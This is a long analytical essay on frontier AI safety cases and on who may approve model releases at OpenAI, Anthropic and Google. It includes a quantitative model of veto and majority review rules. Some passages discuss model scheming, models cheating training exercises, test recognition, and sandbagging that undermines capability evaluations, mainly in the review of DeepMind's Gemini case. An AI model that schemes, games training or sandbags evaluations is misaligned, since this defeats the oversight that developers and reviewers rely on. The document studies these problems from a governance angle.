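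Flexibility is much easier to justify for test methods than for the amount of risk. Tests go out of date, but a company could commit in advance to a limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills thousands, and let staff change the tests as often as necessary. Staff could not measure such a small chance directly, so their estimate would still depend on judgement. But an outside expert could argue that the true figure was nearer 1 in 1,000, whereas a word like "sufficiently" is hard to dispute. Companies could also write down, before they see any results, which findings would make them reject the safety argument.

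### What goes into the documents

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover the evidence, the remaining risk and the benefits, as well as how the company chose which dangers to examine and whether a model has crossed any of the recommended thresholds. Staff assess the remaining risk from each danger separately and overall. If Anthropic thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, it must say so, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of rivals' models.

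If Anthropic relies on the marginal-risk argument while the risk from the whole industry is high, its report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument harder to use casually. But a company seldom knows exactly how its rivals protect their models, so the comparison may be the weakest part of the report.

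In each report, Anthropic must also cover changes in its safeguards since the previous report and decisions it made in that period to use certain powerful models internally. It must discuss whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This is valuable because a safety case is partly a prediction, and few people check their past predictions unless they have to.

Anthropic commits to a full external review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and has redactions that would prevent readers from judging the conclusions themselves. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They receive an almost unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The report goes to the board once executives have approved it, and Anthropic may send it to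 the reviewers up to a week later, so the outside review can begin after the main decision.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply the idea of a safety case to training. This is harder because the model changes as it trains, and staff have to argue about abilities and behaviour it may not have yet. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of ability brings new complexity.

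The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under OpenAI's guidelines, a safety case should cover the training itself, the sandbox and the monitoring. During training, staff review the data and use AI agents to find and repair flawed exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. Red-teamers keep attacking the sandbox, and staff store tamper-proof records of what the model did. The monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misaligned behaviour, even if they raise many false alarms.

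Some of these rules require little judgement. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert before a set deadline, the training run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, researchers should experiment to find out how the behaviour arose, and the company should publish the findings. According to 卜, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them in the following weeks.

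### A case written to prove safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long warned that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. If a manager asks an engineer to show that an aircraft is safe, the engineer will naturally collect reasons to think so. A long document full of them can make everyone more confident even if no one has looked hard for a fault that could cause a crash.

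In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The official Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the danger. But the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service was safe anyway, and treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. A team at the Ministry of Defence then rated the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft as "tolerable".

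Independent review, the usual answer to Leveson's criticism, can correct the bias only if the reviewers have the time, knowledge and determination to find out what is wrong. In the Nimrod case, the independent adviser was the defence company QinetiQ, which endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried such a challenge on a frontier AI model. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Most of the authors worked through the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a non-profit group, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped create the review method, Assurance 2.0. The reviewers followed Leveson and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on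 a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, so a model lacking either would not pose this danger. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

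The aim of Assurance 2.0 is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. The reviewers first read the case separately and listed their concerns, so that they would not simply adopt each other's views. Two of them then checked every step of the argument, each taking one branch, and criticised each other's work. They attached the defeaters they found, meaning reasons to doubt the argument, to the relevant steps. The team also mapped ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

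Some of the gaps were basic. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case applied to internal deployment, but DeepMind did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. It also did not specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and other software that people might connect to it. And it listed defeaters of its own without estimating the risk from them or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

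The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had supported it largely by analogy with employees, whom ordinary oversight has usually kept from sabotaging their companies. The reviewers cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after sending millions of mistaken orders in 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. The comparison is imperfect because both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change in the right place can do enormous damage, and a model that needed to get only one such change through would not have to deceive people for long.

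The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. Suppose a model without the ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 5% of the time. If a reviewer starts with even odds, a failure raises her confidence that the model lacks the ability to 95%. But if a capable model would fail half the time, because the test is poor or the model is sandbagging, the same result raises her confidence to only about 66%. The reviewers did not assign such numbers because they thought the choices would be too subjective. They judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use.

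Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests, could also undermine both branches of the argument at once. If DeepMind were 90% sure that Gemini lacked stealth and, independently, 90% sure that it lacked awareness, it could be 99% sure that Gemini lacked at least one of them. But if Gemini sandbagged on both sets of tests, both conclusions would be wrong for the same reason, so DeepMind could not rely on the extra confidence. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not shown that sandbagging was absent.

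It is hard to say whether the review would have changed a decision, because Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. DeepMind had also published the model's documentation in June 2025, ten months before the review appeared. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, attributed its gaps to the state of the field, and did not conclude that Gemini was dangerous. But they hold that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters are unresolved, so if a release had depended on this case, they would probably have sent the case back for more work. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected it early and asked for the missing material.

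DeepMind's defenders could answer that this standard would stop almost any frontier model. The reviewers think behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision, because the tests don't show what is happening inside the model. They want evidence about how the company built the model and how well it manages risk, as regulators demand in aviation and medicine. Labs can provide some of this evidence now, but OpenAI's comments on its own guidelines suggest they are far from providing all of it.

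Time is the more immediate obstacle. One round of this review took about four person-months, and the reviewers expect companies under commercial pressure to want something quicker. Outside reviewers could begin while a model is in training, but they would be checking an argument about a model that was still changing.

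## Who may approve a release at each company

A reviewer who finds a flaw in a safety case can stop a release only if her company's rules give her that power. Those rules should establish who decides whether a model needs a review, whether the evidence is good enough, whether to release the model, and whether to reverse that decision. OpenAI names someone for each decision, and its chief executive has final authority within management. Anthropic has two people make the main decisions jointly. Google promises that someone will accept the risk before a release but doesn't publish who.

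OpenAI's approval chain comes from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, which still seems to be in force in December 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was already rewriting the document in August, but in September it was still using the framework's thresholds to classify Astra. Anthropic's rules are in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, and Google's are in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 17 April 2026.

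### Whether a model needs a review

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already covers the risks. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release, and any agent for staff use only that is a substantial advance. An older model may also need a new review if OpenAI lets customers train it further on their own data or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the earlier report may no longer apply. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides.

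This power is important because a model outside the framework gets no Capabilities Report for the SAG to read. But the SAG can only settle doubts that someone brings to it, and OpenAI doesn't specify who must do so. For example, the framework covers small updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in ability, but a product team that considers its update routine may not run the tests that would reveal such a gain.

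Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every public model, so the scope decision is mostly about when a new model needs a separate analysis. Anthropic doesn't say who decides that a public model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, or that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for interpreting the policy, so the RSO presumably settles doubtful cases. The 30-day limit for publishing an analysis of an internal model starts when someone decides that the model poses significantly greater risks, so a slow decision delays publication.

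Google assesses every new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses a later version only if the model has become meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks. For example, a version that is much better at finding security flaws would probably need a new assessment, but one that is much better at translating poetry might not. This rule saves Google from repeating the full assessment for every minor update. Its weakness is that staff have to predict whether the old reasons still hold before doing the assessment that would show it. They base that prediction on general benchmarks and sometimes on shorter versions of the danger tests.

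Google can also skip the assessment for a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Someone must first conclude that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. This exception is sensible because the decision doesn't depend on correctly guessing what the model can do.

### Whether the evidence is good enough

At OpenAI, the SAG judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. If its members disagree, the chair makes the group's final decision.

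The SAG relies on other staff for evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute about the team that assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains. Losing the team would not change the SAG's formal powers, but the group would have less expert work to base its judgement on.

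Astra exposed a gap in the rules the SAG has to apply. Version 2 of the framework doesn't specify safeguards for models that reach a Critical threshold. It requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified some, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that the company paused work on the model. By the end of September, OpenAI had declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, and outsiders could check that judgement only against the framework's general standard.

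Anthropic separates the people who write a Risk Report from those who approve it. Subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The drafters may improve the report in response, but the CEO and the RSO also receive the original comments, which makes it harder for a drafter to play down a serious objection. The commenters can't block the report, because only the CEO and the RSO decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

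Google gives the equivalent decision to "the appropriate governance function", which reviews the assessment of residual risk, along with a safety case if the model has reached one of the company's critical levels. Google describes its governance structure in one short paragraph, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, procedures for escalating problems, and "clearly defined" responsibilities. Google doesn't publish the definitions of those responsibilities.

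Google DeepMind has a forum called Launch Review, which might be the governance function or part of it. The framework doesn't mention Launch Review, so it doesn't show whether the forum accepts the risk, who belongs to it or how it decides. Google's February 2025 version was a little more informative because it gave examples of the bodies that would approve a response when a model neared a dangerous level, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. A company with many products may have good reasons to use different bodies for different launches, but it could still list them.

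### Whether to release

OpenAI gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. That person decides whether to accept the residual risk and release the model, and can reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI Leadership also appoints the SAG's members to renewable one-year terms and chooses its chair. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experienced members. They also mean that a member who opposes a launch may need the CEO's approval to stay on a few months later.

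The framework allows the leadership to make decisions without the SAG's participation, and adds that "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it cannot block a decision by prolonging the debate. If the SAG asks for another month of testing, the CEO can therefore approve the release without waiting.

OpenAI didn't limit the filibuster clause to emergencies, so the CEO could use it for an ordinary product launch. The clause is still reasonable in one respect, because an advisory group that could postpone a release forever would in practice have a veto that nobody had decided to give it. An executive may also need to restrict a dangerous model at night, before the group can meet, but OpenAI has a separate fast track for urgent risks.

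The outcome is less clear if the SAG has already found the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High-capability model until the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether they do. An employee could argue that a release against the SAG's finding would break the framework. The CEO could answer that the SAG only recommends, and that the leadership may accept any residual risk. The CEO's reading fits the framework's section on decision-making better, and no one below the board has the authority to enforce the employee's reading.

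At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together make the "ultimate determination" about the risk assessment and the release plans that depend on it. The policy doesn't cover disagreement between them, but the natural reading is that both must approve, so either can block a release. Anthropic also lists approving relevant deployment decisions among the RSO's duties, and that approval would mean little if the CEO could proceed without it.

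The policy doesn't secure the RSO's power to withhold approval. It describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" without specifying who appoints or removes that person. It doesn't refer a deadlock to the board, or forbid the CEO to replace an RSO who refuses to approve a launch. How long an RSO held out might therefore depend on their standing in the company and whether they feared dismissal.

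Anthropic's policy requires both the CEO and the RSO to approve Risk Reports and the plans that follow from them. However, Anthropic often releases models between reports. The policy may then require a separate analysis, but it doesn't state that both must approve that analysis. The RSO still has a general duty to approve deployment decisions, so for these releases the written rules are clearer about the RSO's approval than about the CEO's.

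Google allows an external release only after the governance function has found the residual risk acceptable. The same condition applies to certain high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research, when a model has reached a relevant threshold for research ability or misalignment. As written, this is stricter than OpenAI's rule because it has no exception letting an executive go ahead without the governance function. But the condition offers little protection if the executives responsible for the launch make up that function or can overrule it.

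Other large developers also leave the decision to senior management, at least in the frameworks they published in 2025. Microsoft gave it to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Staff had to send these officers a recommendation that explained, among other things, why the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. If a model exceeded a critical threshold, Amazon's evaluators had to report it to the senior vice president for the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then reviewed the safeguards and decided whether to release the model. Meta gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. xAI planned to give each major danger a "risk owner" responsible for reducing it, which is a different job from approving a release.

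### What OpenAI's legal framework adds

OpenAI's legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, covers some dangers that could fall outside the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as attempts to interfere with an election, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other company policies.

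The legal framework also differs in scope from the Preparedness Framework. It covers models that meet the definitions in the relevant laws, which include thresholds for the computing power used in training. It can therefore cover a model even if the SAG concludes that the Preparedness Framework doesn't apply.

The change in who approves a release is much smaller. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels, but it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. When it introduced the legal framework, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The CEO or a delegate therefore still makes the final decision.

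OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk draws on recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". That qualification may apply only to the experts. If it also applies to the SAG, it is consistent with the filibuster clause, because OpenAI could write the justification without waiting for the group.

OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union, and its board of directors also oversees the models' systemic risks there. The directors' legal responsibility gives them a reason to ask questions, but the framework doesn't require them to sign off before a launch.

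### Who can reverse the decision or change the rules

OpenAI is the most explicit about who can reverse a decision. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself may reverse a decision or order a different course of action. A release goes ahead unless the board intervenes, so the board can stop one only if the directors learn about a problem in time and are willing to overrule the CEO.

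At Anthropic, the CEO and the RSO must promptly send their decision, the Risk Report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects some of the directors. The policy has no specific procedure for reversing an approved release, though the board could presumably reverse one through its ordinary authority over the company. Google sends important safety case updates back to its governance function, which may reconsider the risk, but Google doesn't name anyone who can withdraw a model.

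A company can also avoid an inconvenient rule by rewriting it. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations to the leadership, which decides. The CEO can therefore relax the rules that limit the CEO's own decisions, unless the board objects. At Anthropic, the CEO and RSO propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic's joint approval rule is therefore better protected than OpenAI's rules, because the CEO can't remove the RSO's role in approving releases without the board's agreement.

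Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the updated version. Google doesn't name these bodies or the ones that approve releases.

### The same disagreement at three companies

An invented case shows how much these differences matter. A company wants to launch a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and the launch is set for Tuesday. In a test, red-teamers spread 60 attacks across several accounts, and the monitoring system missed 12. A senior safety reviewer thinks a 20% failure rate is too high and asks for a month to improve the monitoring. The chief executive believes identity checks will deter most attackers and wants to keep the launch date.

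At OpenAI, the reviewer might belong to the SAG. She presents her objection, and if the other members are split, the chair decides what to recommend. Suppose the chair agrees with her, and the group recommends either a month's delay or an immediate release to a small number of security companies. The CEO can accept either option, or reject both, accept the residual risk and launch on Tuesday. The CEO could do this even if the reviewer were the chair, because the chair can decide only what the SAG recommends. The board could reverse the launch, but customers might already be using the model by then.

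At Anthropic, the result depends on the reviewer's job. If she is one of the experts who comment on the Risk Report, the CEO and the RSO can approve the report despite her objection, but they then have to send her comments to the board and the Trust. If she is the RSO, she can refuse to approve the release, and under the natural reading of the policy, the launch can't happen on Tuesday. The CEO could persuade her, offer a narrower release, take the dispute to the board, or try to replace her. Nobody outside the company can know how well her veto would hold up in a serious dispute.

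At Google, the reviewer might help write the assessment of residual risk. If she convinces the governance function that the monitoring is too weak, the framework forbids external release until the function reverses that judgment. If the function disagrees with her, she can use Google's escalation procedures, but the company doesn't publish who receives escalated cases. An outsider can't predict the result without knowing whether the chief executive sits on the governance function or can overrule it.

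Suppose that on Monday a competitor releases an equally capable model with almost no monitoring. The chief executive argues that attackers can already get this help elsewhere, so a Tuesday launch would add little risk. Google allows its reviewers to consider this argument when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. At OpenAI and Anthropic, using it can trigger extra requirements.

### When a competitor's model lowers the bar

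OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

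These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but the SAG still advises and the CEO or a delegate still decides. The minimum level of protection depends on the competitor's safeguards, so if the competitor has almost none, OpenAI could satisfy that condition with weak ones.

Such a decision can go out of date. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse a model and always choose the one with the weakest safeguards. A competitor's safeguards stop 50% of attempts, so 500 succeed. A second company then weakens its safeguards so that they stop 60% of attempts instead of 95%. The attackers still choose the competitor's model, so 500 attempts still succeed, and the second company can truthfully claim that it has added no risk. If the competitor later improves its safeguards to stop 99% of attempts, the attackers switch to the second company's model, and 400 succeed. Only 50 would have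 succeeded if the second company had kept its original safeguards. OpenAI's clause sets no deadline for restoring safeguards once the competitor improves, so someone would have to notice the change and reopen the decision.

OpenAI also has an easier way to take other companies' models into account. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the "baseline risk from other deployments." The framework doesn't clearly distinguish this from a formal reduction in the required safeguards, which OpenAI would have to announce. The SAG could conclude that modest safeguards are sufficient because of what competitors have released, and OpenAI might not regard that as lowering its standard.

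Anthropic's main protection is to require more approvals when a marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

This makes it harder for an executive to use pressure from a competitor as a justification. The weak point is that Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the argument has played a "major role", so the question may fall to the RSO, who interprets the policy. An executive could avoid the extra approvals by describing the argument as one consideration among several. Anthropic has a better rule for deciding whether a Risk Report is so heavily redacted that it may need an outside review. Any one of the RSO, the CEO, the board or the Trust can make that judgement. The company could use the same rule for marginal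 risk.

The clause also requires approval of a Risk Report, but a competitor may release its model months before the next report is due. If Anthropic wanted to respond with a launch the following week, its policy doesn't specify which document the board and the Trust would approve. Since the clause is meant to govern decisions to move forward, a cautious reader would conclude that they must consent before the launch, but an executive in a hurry could conclude that their consent isn't needed first.

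If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection, and it could do the same at a similar or lower cost, it promises to make a significant effort to match that protection, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the competitor it cites.

A stronger rule would combine OpenAI's tighter limit on how far safeguards can fall with Anthropic's stronger requirement that someone other than the usual executives agree. It would also need an expiry date, so that the company had to check again whether the competitor's model still justified the lower standard.

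Even a strict clause can't fully solve the problem of companies citing one another. If five companies have similar models, each can argue that withdrawing its own would change little because the other four would remain. All five may be right, but none has taken responsibility for the combined risk. Anthropic gives this problem as a reason for separating its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to maintain promises it won't keep. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

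### The case for one accountable executive

OpenAI's approach has the advantage that everyone knows who made the decision. If a release causes serious harm, the CEO can't blame a committee in which each member assumed that someone else had checked the evidence. One person can also bring together information that safety staff may not have, such as a customer's urgent need for a defensive tool. If a tester finds a dangerous flaw an hour before launch, a single executive can stop the release quickly because nobody has to assemble a majority.

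The objection is that the person who approves the release is also responsible for revenue. A delay hurts the business immediately, and investors, customers and product teams will notice. The harm from a bad release may never happen, and if it does, it will mostly fall on people outside the company.

Suppose a one-month delay would cost a company $200 million, while launching now would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that causes $300 billion in damage. The expected damage is $300 million, so on these figures the company should wait. But if courts could recover at most $50 billion from the company, its own expected loss would be only $50 million, and an executive who considered only the company's finances would launch. The executive might be honest and well informed and still make the wrong choice for everyone else. (The figures leave out the benefits to users of an earlier release, which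 could change the answer for a very useful model.)

Defenders of a single decision-maker can point out that chief executives care about more than money, and that a disaster could destroy their reputation and their company. These concerns restrain an executive most when a risk is large enough to frighten them personally, and less when disaster seems unlikely and a competitor's launch is days away. The CEO's power to choose the SAG's members and chair adds to this weakness, because an executive who would never openly overrule the group might still prefer to appoint people who seldom object.

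A company could keep much of the benefit of having one accountable person while giving that person less control over the safety finding. A safety officer or panel could decide whether the evidence was good enough. The CEO could then hold back a model that passed, for commercial reasons, but could not release one that failed. Anthropic's rules come closest to this, if the RSO's approval really is necessary. The safety officer would need some protection from dismissal, and the company would have to accept that an overcautious officer could delay useful products.

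If OpenAI keeps the final decision with its CEO, it could at least tell the public when the CEO rejects a recommendation from the SAG. Employees can already ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendations, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose rejections publicly. Outsiders can't easily hold an executive accountable for ignoring a warning they don't know about.

### The approval chains compared

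| Company and rules | Does the model need a review? | Is the evidence good enough? | Who decides on release? | Who can reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, 15 April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | The SAG decides unclear cases | The SAG assesses it, and its chair makes the group's final decisions; the leadership can reject the finding | The CEO or a delegate, who can act without the SAG | The board |
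| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Presumably the RSO, who interprets the policy | The CEO and the RSO, after experts draft the report and others comment | The CEO and the RSO jointly, with no rule for disagreement; the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role | No specific procedure; presumably the board |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Required for each new frontier model before its first external release, with an exception for low-risk releases; nobody named for later versions | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Nobody named, but the governance function must first accept the risk | Nobody named; the governance function reviews major updates to a safety case |

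## Majority, unanimity and veto: how the rule changes the result

A release might need one person's approval, two people's, or a majority vote on a panel. These rules can give very different results even with the same reviewers and evidence.

### Five reviewers and one model

Suppose five reviewers examine a model independently. If the model is unsafe, meaning it would cause serious harm after release, each reviewer objects with probability 0.6. If it is safe, each objects with probability 0.1, because careful people sometimes raise false alarms. These numbers are invented, but they allow an exact comparison of the voting rules.

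If every reviewer has a veto, a release needs unanimous approval. An unsafe model gets through only if all five reviewers miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. A safe model gets through only if nobody raises a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The group therefore blocks 99% of unsafe models and 41% of safe ones.

Under majority rule, three reviewers must object. The chance that at least three object to an unsafe model is:

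10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four reviewers object, respectively. For a safe model, replacing 0.6 with 0.1 and 0.4 with 0.9 gives about 0.009. A majority rule therefore blocks about 68% of unsafe models and 0.9% of safe ones.

Now suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are unsafe. Under the veto, the company releases about 1 unsafe model and 531 safe ones, so about 0.2% of its released models are unsafe. Under majority rule, it releases about 32 unsafe models and 892 safe ones, so 3.4% are unsafe. A released model is about 18 times more likely to be unsafe under majority rule, but the veto holds back 369 safe models instead of 8.

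A company can also choose any other number of objections:

| Objections needed to block | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models blocked | Unsafe share of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | 99% | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% | 1.0% |
| 3 (majority) | 68% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.05% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.001% | 9.3% |

Requiring two objections looks attractive here because it still stops nine in ten unsafe models and blocks a fifth as many safe ones as the veto does.

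### When blocking is worth its cost

The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. Let D be the cost of needlessly delaying a safe model, L the loss from releasing a harmful one, and p the probability that the model is harmful. Releasing it has an expected loss of p × L. Blocking it wastes D if the model was safe, for an expected loss of (1 − p) × D. The company should release the model only if:

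p × L < (1 − p) × D

which rearranges to:

p < D/(D + L)

If a needless delay costs $100 million and a harmful release costs $10 billion, blocking the release is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 100/10,100, or about 1%. This assumes that blocking prevents the harm. If the company waits a month and then releases the same model with the same safeguards, it pays for the delay without preventing the harm.

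The company can use the number of objections to judge whether a model's risk exceeds the threshold. Among the 1,000 models, exactly one reviewer objects to about 8 unsafe models and 295 safe ones, so a model with one objection has about a 2.5% chance of being unsafe. The chance is 0.2% with no objections, 26% with two and 83% with three. At a threshold of 1%, a single objection should stop the release. If a harmful release would cost only $1 billion, the threshold rises to 9% and the company should stop the release only if at least two reviewers object. If it would cost $200 million, the threshold is 33% and majority rule is best.

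In this example, a veto is the right rule when a harmful release would be about 38 to 519 times as bad as a needless delay. Above that range, the company shouldn't release the model even if all five reviewers approve, because they might all have missed the danger.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1988) worked out the general case for a group that accepts or rejects projects. They found the group should require more approvals when projects are worse on average or when bad ones cause larger losses. Majority rule is best if each member is as likely to accept a bad project as to reject a good one, and a project picked at random would break even. The five reviewers' error rates are far from equal, since each reviewer misses 40% of unsafe models but objects to only 10% of safe ones.

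The same reasoning could justify different rules for different releases. If only 1% of routine updates were unsafe, a single objection would leave a risk of about 0.2%, and a company with a 1% risk threshold should release the update. Two objections would leave a risk of about 3%, so the company should hold the update back. A company that gives every reviewer a veto over every small update is probably too cautious.

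Sah and Stiglitz also found that a larger group should require more approvals, but that the requirement should rise by less than the number of people added. If a company doubles the panel to ten and lets each member keep a veto, it blocks 65% of safe models. A company that adds reviewers should therefore reconsider how many must approve.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. But reviewers at one company often read the same report, trust the same tests and worry about the same dangers, so they may all miss the same thing.

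Suppose one in five unsafe models has a danger that no test covers. To the reviewers it looks like a safe model, so each objects only 10% of the time. They object to other unsafe models 72.5% of the time, which keeps each reviewer's overall rate at 60%. The veto now blocks:

0.8 × (1 − 0.275⁵) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.88

The share of unsafe models that get past the veto rises from 1% to 12%, and the share of released models that are unsafe rises from 0.2% to 2.2%, although no individual reviewer has become less accurate. Majority rule performs about the same as before, blocking about 70% of unsafe models. The veto still stops 41% of the models with the hidden danger, but only because a reviewer happens to object to something harmless.

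At a threshold of 1%, the company should now hold the model back even when nobody objects, because five approvals leave a 2.2% risk. Changing the voting rule can't solve this. The company needs a reviewer who can find problems the others can't, such as an outside team with its own tests. If all five reviewers always reach the same view, they provide no more information than one, and every rule in the table blocks 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones.

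Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, expect a majority vote to reduce systematic bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Employees who all own shares in the company and want the launch to succeed may lean the same way, however many of them vote.

### Why a reviewer with a veto may approve despite her doubts

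A veto can also change how people vote. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied this effect in juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). If a conviction requires unanimity, a juror's vote changes the result only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror who realizes this may think that so many other people can't all be wrong, and vote to convict despite her own doubts. In a safety review, approving a release corresponds to convicting, and releasing an unsafe model to convicting an innocent person.

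For example, a company might accept at most a 5% chance that a model is unsafe, and one of its five reviewers might have doubts. On her own evidence, the chance is 40%. But her veto matters only if the other four approve, and if they are voting honestly, their approval lowers the chance to 2.5%. That is below the threshold, so she can do better by approving.

If everyone with doubts did this, approvals would carry no information. Feddersen and Pesendorfer looked for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which nobody can improve the result by changing only her own vote. In the equilibrium for this example, each doubtful reviewer approves about 14% of the time, and the share of unsafe models that get through rises from 1.0% to 2.7%.

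Adding reviewers makes this worse. With ten reviewers, each one who has doubts still approves about 53% of the time, and 3.7% of unsafe models get through. If all ten were honest, about 0.01% would get through.

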